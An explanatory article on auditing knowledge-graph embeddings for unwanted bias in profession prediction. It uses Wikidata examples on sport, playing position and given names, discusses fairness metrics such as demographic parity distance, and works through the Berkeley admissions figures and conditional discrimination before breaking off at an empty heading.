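# Telling Job-Relevant Attributes from Unwanted Bias in Audits: Sport, Playing Position and Given Names

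## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A bias audit systematically measures whether a system's outputs vary with personal attributes that may be improper grounds for treating people differently. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) audits systems that predict a person's profession from an encyclopedic database. It ranks the kinds of fact recorded about people by how strongly each is associated with the predicted profession. Playing position on a team, sport and given name all rank high.

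The auditors wrote that a practitioner might leave position and sport alone because both relate to what the person does for a living. They suggested that the practitioner might still remove the influence of the given name, since a name should not normally affect an occupation.

Most readers will probably agree at once with the practitioner, who would keep playing position and remove given name. The ranking by itself gives no reason to agree, because it placed playing position well above given name. The reasons come from general knowledge about sport and names. Deciding whether that knowledge is good enough, and how anyone could test it, is harder than the example suggests.

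### Knowledge graphs, triples and embeddings

A knowledge graph is a database that holds facts as triples. Each triple consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, and the relation is the type of link between the other two. The result about sport and names comes from a benchmark dataset drawn from Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit and that held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. In simplified form, the facts about the English goalkeeper Mary Earps look like this:

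- (Mary Earps, given name, Mary)
- (Mary Earps, gender, female)
- (Mary Earps, place of birth, Nottingham)
- (Mary Earps, sport, association football)
- (Mary Earps, position played on team, goalkeeper)
- (Mary Earps, occupation, association football player)

All six triples have the same form, which doesn't show that her playing position is part of her job or that her name is incidental to it. Nottingham and association football are also entities with their own triples, so the graph connects Earps to everyone who shares her birthplace or her sport.

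Prediction software usually works on embeddings of these facts. An embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents an entity or a relation. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, used lists of 200 numbers. A score function *g* takes the lists for the three parts of a triple and returns a single number, which is higher the more likely the triple is to be correct:

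*s* = *g*(head, relation, tail)

In TransE, one of the simplest methods, the program adds the relation's list of numbers to the head entity's list and compares the sum with the tail entity's list. If training has gone well, the sum for Earps and "occupation" is closer to the list for "association football player" than to the list for "astronomer".

To train the embeddings, Fisher and colleagues generated 1,000 false triples for each true one by replacing the entity at one end with a random one, as in (Mary Earps, occupation, astronomer). The program then adjusted the numbers so that the true triple scored above the false ones. Over many adjustments, the 200 numbers for Earps come to reflect every triple in which she appears, including those for her name, gender and position. No single column holds her given name, so an engineer cannot delete it from the finished embedding. Removing a relation's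 influence, usually called debiasing, therefore means changing the training data, the training procedure or the embeddings themselves.

### Profession prediction

Profession prediction is the task of supplying the last of the six triples, if it is missing, from the rest. One method is to try each profession as the tail of (Mary Earps, occupation, ?) and compare the scores. Another is to train a separate classifier to predict a profession from a person's embedding, as Keidar and colleagues did for their ranking.

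The practical motive is that knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *A Review of Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022) describes the general task as completing triples such as (Einstein, ?, Germany), where one part is unknown. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites a 2014 finding by Google that 71% of the people in Freebase, a graph that Google owned and later closed, had no known place of birth and 75% had no known nationality. In 2016, Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it.

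Other products then use the graph and its embeddings. Keidar and colleagues list personalised recommendation, question answering and improving language models. A question-answering service searching for footballers born in Nottingham will miss Earps if her occupation is missing from the graph and no system has filled it in.

Researchers also use occupation as their standard test case. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, surveyed 18 articles on social bias in knowledge graphs. In AIhub's *The lifecycle of "facts"* (2022), an interview about the survey, Kraft said that all of the works used occupation as the outcome. Much less is known about how such systems behave when they predict a person's other attributes.

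### Association and unwanted bias

Audits of knowledge graphs commonly start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or religion for which law or ethics restricts treating people differently. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) tests predicted occupations for bias by gender and age, for people from 21 regions of the world. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses gender as the sensitive attribute in Wikidata and nationality in two other graphs.

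Keidar and colleagues measured many relations and used the scores to select some for attention. They argued that an auditor who picks the attributes by hand brings preconceptions to the choice and can overlook less obvious sources of bias, such as a ZIP code or a given name. However, their approach also flags relations like sport, which is not usually treated as a protected attribute. Given name is not on the usual lists of protected attributes either, so a difference in legal protection cannot be what justifies removing the name and keeping the sport.

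The scores measure association, which is a statistical dependence between an attribute and an outcome, whether acceptable or not. Unwanted bias is an association that, for a stated normative reason, should not affect the outcome. The word "bias" is used for both. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, uses the neutral sense and defines bias as any systematic difference in treatment between people, groups or objects. In that sense every working classifier is biased, because treating all subgroups equally would mean giving every case the same label. Kraft and Usbeck use the critical sense, in which a biased system deviates unfairly in how it represents a social group.

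The two senses are easy to confuse. The 2021 audit found that predicted professions differ a great deal between people who play a given position and people who do not. Gender did not enter into that score, but Kraft and Usbeck's survey reports that the audit found playing position to be the most consistently "gender-biased" relation.

Three predictions show why an auditor who finds an association must still judge whether it is unfair. In the first, a system predicts that Earps is a footballer because she is a goalkeeper. The link is strong because keeping goal is what she does at work. The inference can fail, since a goalkeeper might play hockey or handball instead, but nobody would call it unfair.

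In the second case, a system predicts that a nun is a woman. Fisher and colleagues counted 1,754 women and 8 men with that profession in Wikidata, and they class nun among the professions that are female by definition. They could not have concluded this from the count alone. Their figures for military commanders are even more lopsided, at 1,077 men and no women, yet nothing in the meaning of "military commander" excludes women. For bankers, at 6,664 men and 280 women, Fisher and colleagues thought one might want the prediction to be neutral. They declined to draw up a fixed list of professions that may vary with gender because, in their view, the decision depends on the user and the application.

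Suppose two people have identical entries except for their first names, and a system rates one of them more likely to be an engineer. A first name is not part of an engineer's work, but using it may still make the predictions more accurate on average. Names carry information about sex and origin, and Wikidata's engineers in the same counts were 27,333 men and 1,124 women. An auditor who objects to the name's influence therefore cannot rely on accuracy and has to explain why using the name is wrong even when it improves the predictions.

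Associations in the graph also partly reflect how it was made. Kraft and Usbeck collect figures showing that about 70% of the people in Wikidata are male and 20% female, and that researcher is the most frequent occupation, though only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. An association can therefore come from the world, from the volunteers' choice of whom to write about, or both.

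Whether an association is unwanted also depends on what the system is for, so that judgment is incomplete until the use is specified. ISO/IEC gives the example of age, which may be an unacceptable basis for judging a job application but critical for evaluating a medical procedure. Similarly, Keidar and colleagues say that one would want to remove the influence of gender from a system that answers questions about historical figures, but that in medical data it can be valuable for a proper diagnosis.

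### Completing facts and choosing whom to hire

Two uses matter most for judging sport, position and name: fact completion, where a system fills in what a database lacks about people, and hiring, where a system helps decide who gets a job. "Profession" means something different in each. In fact completion, it is an existing fact that an editor can look up, so Earps is a footballer whatever a system predicts. In hiring, it is a job the applicant doesn't have yet, and the system's output helps determine whether they get it.

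In fact completion, removing a legitimate link makes the database worse, and it may do so unevenly. FB3M, an extract of Freebase that Fisher and colleagues analysed, contained 13,321 male association football players and 227 female ones. If an engineer removed the influence of sport and position because both scored high in an audit, the system would have to rely on the remaining attributes, and for a woman born in Nottingham most of those point away from football. A debiasing step meant to make predictions fairer could therefore make women footballers harder to recognise. This is an inference from the counts, and no one has run this exact test, but it is a reason to doubt that removing more is always the cautious choice. Debiasing may also reduce accuracy more generally, since *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* reports a clearer trade-off between accuracy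 and fairness in knowledge graphs than in the datasets used previously.

Keeping an unwanted link does a different kind of damage. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a fact checker that uses embeddings to decide whether to accept a new triple. If the embeddings associate politics with men, the checker is less likely to accept a true statement that a woman is a politician. Kraft and Usbeck use the American presidency as an example. A graph that lists only male presidents is accurate about the past, but a system that infers from it that a woman cannot or will not hold the office is treating past cases as a rule. The people affected may never learn of these errors. If the system also writes its guesses back into the graph, the next round of training uses data that are more skewed.

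Kraft and Usbeck define allocational harm as an unfair distribution of chances and resources, and representational harm as distorted or missing portrayals of a group. Errors in fact completion mostly cause representational harm until another product acts on them. Errors in hiring cause allocational harm directly, because they deprive someone of a chance at a job.

An auditor can also remove too much. An ISO/IEC report describes a university that hires people with relevant qualifications far more often than their share of the population would predict. The policy is biased in the neutral sense, but according to the report it can still be fair, provided that how the university decides which qualifications are relevant does not discriminate against particular groups. An audit that removed the association between qualifications and hiring would harm qualified applicants and leave the university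 with a worse basis for choosing. As an opposite example, the report describes a policy that rejects every candidate. This policy treats everyone the same, but qualified people would rightly call it unfair.

The proviso about relevance matters because an attribute can sound relevant and still do harm. A résumé filter that favours years of continuous service seems to reward reliability. As ISO/IEC notes, it automatically disadvantages carers who return to work after time away, and a similar filter can mark down casual workers whose histories consist of many short contracts. If such a link is unwanted and stays in place, people lose jobs they could have done well, and the employer sees only a ranking that appears sensible. Like sport and playing position, unbroken service seems obviously connected with work, but employment law can require an employer to show that a criterion is related to the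 job.

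## How the audit scores each relation, and what it found

Keidar and colleagues calculated how much a classifier's predictions differ between people who share an attribute value and people who do not. They used the same calculation for goalkeepers as for people named Mary. The scores depend partly on choices unrelated to either attribute, such as how many professions to count and how to average over names that only a few people share.

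### From embeddings to predicted professions

The audit covers FB15k-237, a small benchmark taken from Freebase, and Wikidata5m, a much larger extract of Wikidata. All the scores for sport, position and given name come from Wikidata5m. For each dataset, Keidar and colleagues compared embeddings from the methods TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE. TransE adds the numbers for the parts of a triple, DistMult and ComplEx multiply them, and RotatE represents a relation as a rotation. The auditors trained the FB15k-237 embeddings themselves and downloaded ready-made ones for Wikidata5m.

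To train the profession classifier, the audit kept the five most common professions in FB15k-237 and the ten most common in Wikidata5m, and relabelled the rest "other". It scored each relation by comparing predictions for people with and without each of the relation's tail values, such as "goalkeeper" or "Mary". It excluded values that appeared fewer than ten times in the test set.

It is not entirely clear which classifier the researchers used for Wikidata5m. The main text describes using a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, for both datasets. According to the appendix, they tried a random forest and a small neural network and chose the network for Wikidata5m. The appendix is probably right, because it is more specific and its accuracy table for Wikidata5m also names the network.

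On Wikidata5m, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.63 with RotatE to 0.70 with TransE. Balanced accuracy, which gives every profession equal weight so that the common ones don't dominate, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. On FB15k-237, accuracy was only about 0.50 to 0.52, and balanced accuracy was only about 0.33 to 0.36.

That is a modest result, because the embeddings probably already encoded the professions the classifier had to predict. Keidar and colleagues trained the FB15k-237 embeddings on the entire dataset, including the profession triples. The usual split of Wikidata5m puts more than 99.999% of its triples into training, according to Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*. Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, avoided this problem by deleting the occupation triple for half the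 people in each occupation before training. Without that step, the audit's scores are better evidence of associations already in the graph than of the mistakes a system would make when a profession is missing.

### Demographic parity distance

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if its predictions are statistically independent of the attribute in question. Demographic parity distance (DPD) measures how far it falls short. For one attribute value *s* and one profession *a*, the distance is

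DPD(*s*, *a*) = |P(*ŷ* = *a* | *s* = 1) − P(*ŷ* = *a* | *s* = 0)|

where *ŷ* is the predicted profession, *s* = 1 means that a person has the value and *s* = 0 means that the person does not. Adding up the distances for all professions gives DPD(*s*).

Here is the calculation for one playing position, with invented rates and only three classes:

| Predicted profession | People with the position | People without it | Absolute difference |
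|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Politician | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.20** |

The maximum DPD is 2, however many professions there are. A classifier reaches it when it never predicts the same profession for the two groups. Half the DPD is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the example, that share is 60%.

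The DPD formula does not use a person's true profession, so it cannot separate mistaken predictions from correct ones, and a more accurate classifier can score worse. Keidar and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every photographer is Christian. An accurate classifier would have a high DPD for being Christian, while one that guessed at random would have a low DPD.

Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) decided against using DPD in *Diversity matters*, partly for this reason. They objected that it reflects bias in the underlying data more than bias added by the embedding method, and that it depends heavily on the classifier and the number of classes. Merging professions into fewer classes can hide differences. If astronomers and nuns were both classed as "other", a relation could separate them perfectly without that showing up in DPD. For the same reason, a DPD from the six classes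 of FB15k-237 is not comparable with one from the eleven classes of Wikidata5m.

The formula also does not specify the comparison group. Few politicians have a sport on record, so if "people without football" includes people with no recorded sport, the score compares footballers with politicians and painters. If it includes only people with another sport, the comparison is with athletes such as tennis players. Names raise a similar problem, since *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) found that only 62% of the people in Wikidata had a given name on record. Keidar and colleagues do not say how they treated people with no recorded value.

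### Averaging over many values

A relation such as given name has many possible values, and each has its own DPD. Keidar and colleagues took the plain average:

DPD(relation) = (1/*n*) × [DPD(value 1) + … + DPD(value *n*)]

A name with ten bearers therefore counts as much as a name with ten thousand. The average also hides how the scores vary. A relation whose values all score 0.6 gets the same result as one where half score 1.2 and half score 0, though an auditor might want to treat the two differently. Schwertmann and colleagues point out that the audit does not discuss how the choice of average affects what the score means.

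Rare values also push the average up by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that common summaries of the gaps between groups come out too high when the groups are small. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so chance deviations above and below the true rate add up instead of cancelling. The paper covers gaps in model performance, but the same argument applies to gaps in predicted rates.

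The effect can be large at the audit's cut-off of ten people. Suppose a name has no connection with profession, and its ten bearers have the same chances as everyone else of a prediction of footballer (0.30), politician (0.20) or other (0.50). The true DPD is 0, but ten people will seldom split exactly three, two and five, so the measured DPD will average about 0.33. For a name with 1,000 bearers, the average falls to about 0.03. Splitting "other" into more professions can only raise these numbers.

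Some of the score for given name is probably noise of this kind, but the audit does not include the group sizes needed to estimate how much. Correcting for this noise can change a conclusion. On a standard dataset of American incomes, Lum and colleagues found statistically significant gaps between groups when they used uncorrected measures, but the gaps were no longer significant after they allowed for small groups.

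### The scores for position, sport and given name

Keidar and colleagues reported DPD for six of the most common relations in Wikidata5m:

| Relation | TransE | ComplEx | RotatE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played on team | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Sport | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Given name | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
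| Languages spoken | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Place of birth | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Playing position scores highest and sport second highest with every embedding method. Half of each score is the share of predictions that would have to change for one group's predictions to match everyone else's. On average, that share is 56% to 63% for people who play a particular position and 26% to 32% for people with a particular given name.

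Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why playing position scores highest. Noise raises the scores of relations with many rare values, and given names are more likely to have those than playing positions are, so correcting for it would probably widen the gap between the two. The order lower in the table is much less certain. With RotatE, citizenship scores higher than given name, and with DistMult, sport is only 0.04 ahead of given name. These figures put given name in the same group as citizenship, language and birthplace, so the auditors cannot have singled it out for an exceptional DPD.

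The table has no row for gender because Wikidata5m does not contain that relation, as Schwertmann and colleagues found when they tried to use the dataset. This leaves open whether the name's score mostly reflects sex. FB15k-237 does include gender, which had the lowest DPD of the three relations tested on that dataset, at 0.13 to 0.19. Languages scored 0.19 to 0.23 and nationality 0.28 to 0.36. Gender's low score probably does not mean that it deserves the least attention of the three.

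Keidar and colleagues set no threshold above which a relation counts as biased. They hoped to derive one later, possibly through a test of statistical significance, and warned that a carelessly chosen threshold could introduce biases. A "high" score in the audit is therefore high only relative to others in the same table. A significance test would help rule out noise, but the score for playing position would easily be significant, so the test could not justify leaving that relation uncorrected.

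### Predictive parity distance

The auditors did cite one other number in favour of treating sport and position differently from given name. They described the predictive parity distance (PPD) of both relations as low, and that of given name as relatively high in most embeddings. PPD concerns how often the classifier is right for each group. These are the scores:

| Relation | TransE | ComplEx | RotatE | DistMult |
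|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played on team | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Sport | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Given name | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Languages spoken | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Place of birth | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The description fits sport but not position. Position scores higher than given name with three of the four methods, and in those three it has the highest or joint highest PPD of any relation in the table. Only TransE gives the pattern the auditors describe. On this evidence, an engineer who used PPD to decide which relations to debias might keep sport, but would have no reason to keep position while removing given name.

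It is also uncertain what PPD measures. The text says that predictive parity concerns precision, the share of people predicted to have a profession who really have it. The printed formula is

PPD(*s*, *a*) = |P(*ŷ* = *a* | *y* = *a*, *s* = 1) − P(*ŷ* = *a* | *y* = *a*, *s* = 0)|

where *y* is the true profession, and again the auditors add up the results for all professions. Because the formula starts from people who truly have profession *a*, it gives a difference in recall, the share of those people whom the classifier correctly identifies. Schwertmann and colleagues define both quantities. In their terms the printed formula is the gap in "equality of opportunity", and predictive parity would have *y* and *ŷ* the other way round.

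Gaps in precision and recall can differ widely. Suppose a test set contains 100 male footballers and 10 female ones. The classifier labels 100 men as footballers, 90 of them correctly, and labels 5 women as footballers, all correctly. Precision is 0.90 for men and 1.00 for women, a gap of 0.10 in the women's favour. Recall is 0.90 for men and 0.50 for women, a gap of 0.40 against them, because the classifier assigned half of the women footballers to other professions. Checking whether a database overlooks women in football would require the recall figure. The code repository that Keidar and colleagues list with their paper should show which of the two their program computes.

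The zeros for sport are suspicious under either definition. Under the printed formula, they would mean that the classifier recognised politicians with a given sport on record just as often as other politicians, and likewise for every other class. A classifier that gets about a third of people wrong would rarely produce such equal rates. A more likely explanation is that almost no politicians or actors have a recorded sport, and almost no footballers lack one, so one group was empty in many comparisons. If the program counted an empty comparison as no difference, the result would be zero whether or not the classifier treated the groups equally. The paper does not specify how it handled such cases. The auditors also detected no PPD for languages in FB15k-237.

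A small gap can also come from a model that performs badly for everyone. Schwertmann and colleagues measured gender gaps in predicted occupation using each model's top-ranked answer, which let them compare embeddings with systems built on language models. TransE had almost no gap, with average precision of 0.043 for men and 0.042 for women, but its predictions were nearly useless. The systems with a language model had precision of around 0.5 and larger gaps. Only 149 of the 1,020 occupation facts in the test concerned women, with one female footballer and no female screenwriters, so some of these figures rest on very few people.

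Scores that depend on whether the classifier is right are especially unreliable when there are few examples. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on gender gaps for surgeons and physicians with training samples of 10,000 to 120,000 people. The smallest sample led to only 41 predicted surgeons in the test set, and the gaps in recall and precision varied widely between samples. The gap in predicted rates, which DPD measures, was steadier. DPD is therefore the more dependable of the audit's two scores for rare names and positions, although it ignores whether the predictions are correct.

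### Translational likelihood bias

Translational likelihood bias (TLB) uses the same score function *g* that was used to train the embeddings, so it needs no classifier. Fisher and colleagues devised it after first trying a simpler method, which compared Barack Obama's score for each profession with Michelle Obama's. That method ranked zoologist as the most male profession in Wikidata and military commander among the 20 most female, although the graph contained no female military commanders. The same comparison for Donald and Melania Trump gave almost entirely different lists. The method failed because one person's embedding depends too much on which facts editors have entered about them.

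Fisher and colleagues therefore kept the person fixed and changed only the gender encoded in the embedding. For a person *j*, they defined a quantity that is higher the more male the person is according to the embeddings:

*m* = *g*(*j*, gender, male) − *g*(*j*, gender, female)

The program works out which small change to the person's numbers would raise *m* fastest and takes a short step in that direction, with a step size of 0.01. This produces an adjusted embedding *j*′. The program then checks how the person's score for each profession *p* has moved:

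change for *p* = *g*(*j*′, occupation, *p*) − *g*(*j*, occupation, *p*)

The audit repeats this for every person in the graph and averages the changes. If the average is positive, the embeddings associate the profession with men.

With TransE the calculation reduces to one line. To compare the sum of the head and relation vectors with the tail, Fisher and colleagues took the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The direction that raises *m* fastest is then simply the vector for "male" minus the vector for "female", and

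change for *p* = 0.01 × (male − female) · *p*

The formula no longer depends on the person, so it gives the same result for every person in the graph. It measures only how far the profession's embedding points towards "male" and away from "female".

Banker (0.121) and engineer (0.103) were among the professions that leaned male in Wikidata. When Fisher and colleagues reversed the direction, nun scored 0.174 and nurse 0.108. The scores mostly follow the head counts, with exceptions such as banker, which scored higher than priest (0.089) although women made up about 4% of the bankers and only 1% of the priests. Fisher and colleagues could not say why, and attributed the difficulty to how densely the facts in a graph are connected.

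Their example of a bias that counting would miss is less convincing, because any comparison of rates, including DPD, would have found the same association. Wikidata listed 18 African American publishers and 16 Jewish ones, yet the measure linked the profession with being Jewish. The graph contained 16,280 people recorded as African American and only 1,588 recorded as Jewish, so publishers made up about 0.1% of the first group and 1% of the second.

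Keidar and colleagues applied TLB only to FB15k-237, and its results often differed from DPD's. With TransE, gender had the highest TLB (1.57, against 0.72 for nationality), but nationality had the highest DPD and gender the lowest. With ComplEx and RotatE, the languages relation had the highest TLB. Some results for single professions look like noise. For example, with ComplEx, Prime Minister of Canada was among the five professions most strongly associated with being female. The auditors thought TLB was probably more sensitive to the embedding method because it uses that method's own score function. They published no TLB results for Wikidata5m, so their judgement about sport, position and given name is based only on DPD and PPD.

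### Whether the scores hold up elsewhere

Das and colleagues tested the stability of Fisher's measure on Wikidata entries for people from 13 countries and regions. For each country or region, they ranked occupations by gender bias, once with TransE and once with ComplEx, and compared the two lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on either. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the two lists of the 20 most male-biased occupations had no entry in common, and neither did the two lists for female bias.

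Longer lists did not bring TransE and ComplEx much closer to agreement. Their American lists of the 80 most male-biased occupations had a similarity of 0.01, and two lists drawn at random from the sample's 1,886 occupations would score about 0.02. The Kenyan scores were also close to chance. They were 0.70 for the male lists and 0.63 for the female ones, but the sample had only 100 occupations, so two random lists of 80 would score about 0.67. In both countries, TransE's ranking was practically useless for predicting ComplEx's.

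DPD looks far more robust, since all four embedding methods rank position and sport highest. This is probably because DPD mainly follows the recorded professions, which don't change with the embedding method. Das and colleagues rejected DPD for this reason, and Keidar and colleagues likewise suggested that the common pattern came from the data or the classifier. Keidar and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that position and profession are associated in Wikidata5m, but we can learn little from it about what embedding adds.

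Radstok and colleagues tested the influence of the data by adding women to a small extract of Wikidata. Women were originally 0.9% of the footballers in the data and 2% of the 100 people whom TransE ranked as likeliest to be footballers. After the additions, they were 49.5% of the footballers and 92% of the top 100. For politicians, the share of women rose from 13% to 34% in the data and from 20% to 47% in the predictions. Radstok and colleagues concluded that the data, not the models, are responsible for the bias. The direction of the changes supports this conclusion, but the jump to 92% shows that an embedding can also exaggerate patterns in its training data.

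Results also depend on whose entries an auditor includes. Das and Soni trained classifiers on people from 21 countries and regions and compared how often the classifiers correctly identified men's and women's occupations. The average differences were small. With TransE, recall was 0.90 for men and 0.86 for women. But for individual occupations, the gap could reverse between groups of countries. Basketball player leaned female in a cluster of mostly richer countries and male in a cluster of mostly poorer ones, while diplomat and photographer did the opposite. If the gender gap in basketball varies like this, a worldwide average for "sport" may not describe any country well.

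The details of that pattern are not robust, though. An occupation needed only two men and two women to qualify, so some of the rates must be based on one or two people. The clusters also varied with the embedding method. TransE grouped Argentina with the richer countries and Brazil with the poorer ones, while CompGCN did the reverse.

Even the same method on the same data can give different answers. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) retrained seven kinds of model with five different random seeds, which set things such as the starting values and the order of the training triples. Their models included all four that Keidar and colleagues used, and their datasets included FB15k-237. Overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but individual predictions and the arrangement of the embeddings varied. Taking a vote across several runs helped only a little. The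 point at which training stops can also matter, and according to *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, it often affects fairness scores more in knowledge graphs than in other datasets.

Méroué and colleagues did not measure bias, and an average over many people should vary less than the predictions for each person. Still, Keidar and colleagues reported one score per method, without repeated runs or a margin of error. Position's lead over given name was at least 0.5 with every method, which is probably too large to be an accident of training. Sport's lead over given name with DistMult was 0.04 and might not appear in a second run.

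## Testing an association after accounting for a relevant attribute

Demographic parity distance compares people named Mary with everyone else, even if the two groups play different sports. An auditor who accepts sport as a legitimate reason for predicted professions to differ can instead compare people named Mary whose recorded sport is football with other people whose recorded sport is football. If the predictions still differ, sport cannot fully explain the difference. The best-known comparison of this kind concerns university admissions.

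### The Berkeley admissions figures

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be chance with so many applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared men and women who had applied to the same department. The gap against women disappeared, and the departments together showed a small but statistically significant difference in women's favour. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

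DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reprints figures for six departments from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. With one misprint corrected and totals added, they are:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
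| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. About half the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Freedman and colleagues worked out what the overall rates would have been if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* sets out the arithmetic.

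Almost all of that remaining difference comes from department A. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) attributes it to chance because few women applied there. That is unlikely, because a gap of 20 points is about four standard errors for groups of this size. The women who applied to A may have been better qualified than the men. Comparing applicants within a department doesn't account for other differences between them, and the table has no information on qualifications. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford name unmeasured differences of this sort as a problem for the analysis.

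### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) turned the Berkeley reasoning into a method for auditing and correcting classifiers. Earlier methods had forced a classifier to accept both groups at the same rate. At Berkeley, that would have meant admitting women at much higher rates than men within the same departments. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders followed the 2011 paper with a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013).

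The auditor first names an explanatory attribute, one that the auditor accepts as a legitimate reason for a group difference. At Berkeley it is the department. The method then divides the gap between the groups in two:

whole gap = P(+ | group 1) − P(+ | group 2)

reference rate for *e* = ½ × [P(+ | *e*, group 1) + P(+ | *e*, group 2)]

explained part = sum over all *e* of [P(*e* | group 1) − P(*e* | group 2)] × reference rate for *e*

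unexplained part = whole gap − explained part

Here + is the outcome of interest, such as admission, and *e* is a value of the explanatory attribute, such as department A. The explained part is the gap that would remain if everyone with the same value of the attribute had the same chance of the outcome. For the six Berkeley departments, the explained part is 17.8 percentage points. The whole gap is 14.2 points, so the unexplained part is −3.6 points, with the minus sign meaning that it favours women.

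The reference rate is meant to be the rate that fair decisions would have produced, which nobody can observe. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint between the two groups' rates because they assume that a biased decision-maker adds a fixed amount to one group's scores and subtracts the same amount from the other's. Their example is a fictitious university where 800 women and 200 men apply for medicine, and 200 women and 800 men apply for computer science. Medicine admits 15% of the women and 25% of the men, and computer science admits 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Overall, the university admits 19% of the women and 41% of the men.

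With midpoints of 20% and 40%, the choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 points and leaves 10 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject using each programme's actual admission rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, which would reduce the unexplained part to about 6 points. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the bias against women has already lowered its admission rate. Using that rate as the fair standard would attribute some of the bias to the programme.

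### A worked example with names and football

Suppose an auditor sorts people into two groups by given name and looks at how often a classifier predicts "footballer". The figures are invented:

| | Name group 1 | Name group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a football relation | 60% | 20% |
| Predicted footballers among those with the relation | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted footballers among the rest | 5% | 5% |

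The overall rates are

group 1: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

group 2: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

The gap is 0.34, and an audit that ignored sport would report it as an association between name and profession. The explained part is

(0.60 − 0.20) × 0.90 + (0.40 − 0.80) × 0.05 = 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.34

so football explains the whole gap. Once the auditor knows whether someone has a football relation, the name group says nothing more about the prediction.

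If the classifier instead predicts "footballer" for 95% of the people with the relation in group 1, 85% of those in group 2, and still 5% of everyone else, the overall rates become 0.59 and 0.21, a gap of 0.38. The midpoint for people with the relation is still 0.90, so the explained part is still 0.34 and the unexplained part is 0.04.

The 0.04 looks small because it is an average over everyone, including people with no football relation, whom the classifier treats the same in both groups. Among people with the relation, those in group 2 are ten percentage points less likely to get the prediction. The unexplained part also depends on the reference rate. It would be 0.02 if the auditor took group 1's rates as the fair standard, and 0.06 with group 2's rates.

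The unexplained part can also be zero when the classifier treats the groups unequally. Suppose that, among people with the relation, it predicts "footballer" for 95% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Among people without the relation, it predicts "footballer" for none of group 1 and 10% of group 2. The first difference favours group 1, the second favours group 2, and they cancel exactly in the total. An auditor should therefore look at the separate rates as well as the sum.

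*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an admissions program trained on past decisions by staff at St George's Hospital Medical School. The staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which they took as a sign of poor English. Non-native speakers made more of these mistakes, and the program learned to associate birthplace and address with rejection. It continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved. Comparing applicants with equally good English would have shown a gap by birthplace that language could not explain.

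Keidar and colleagues did not split their scores this way, so it is unclear how much of the DPD for given name would remain among people in the same sport.

### Conditional demographic disparity

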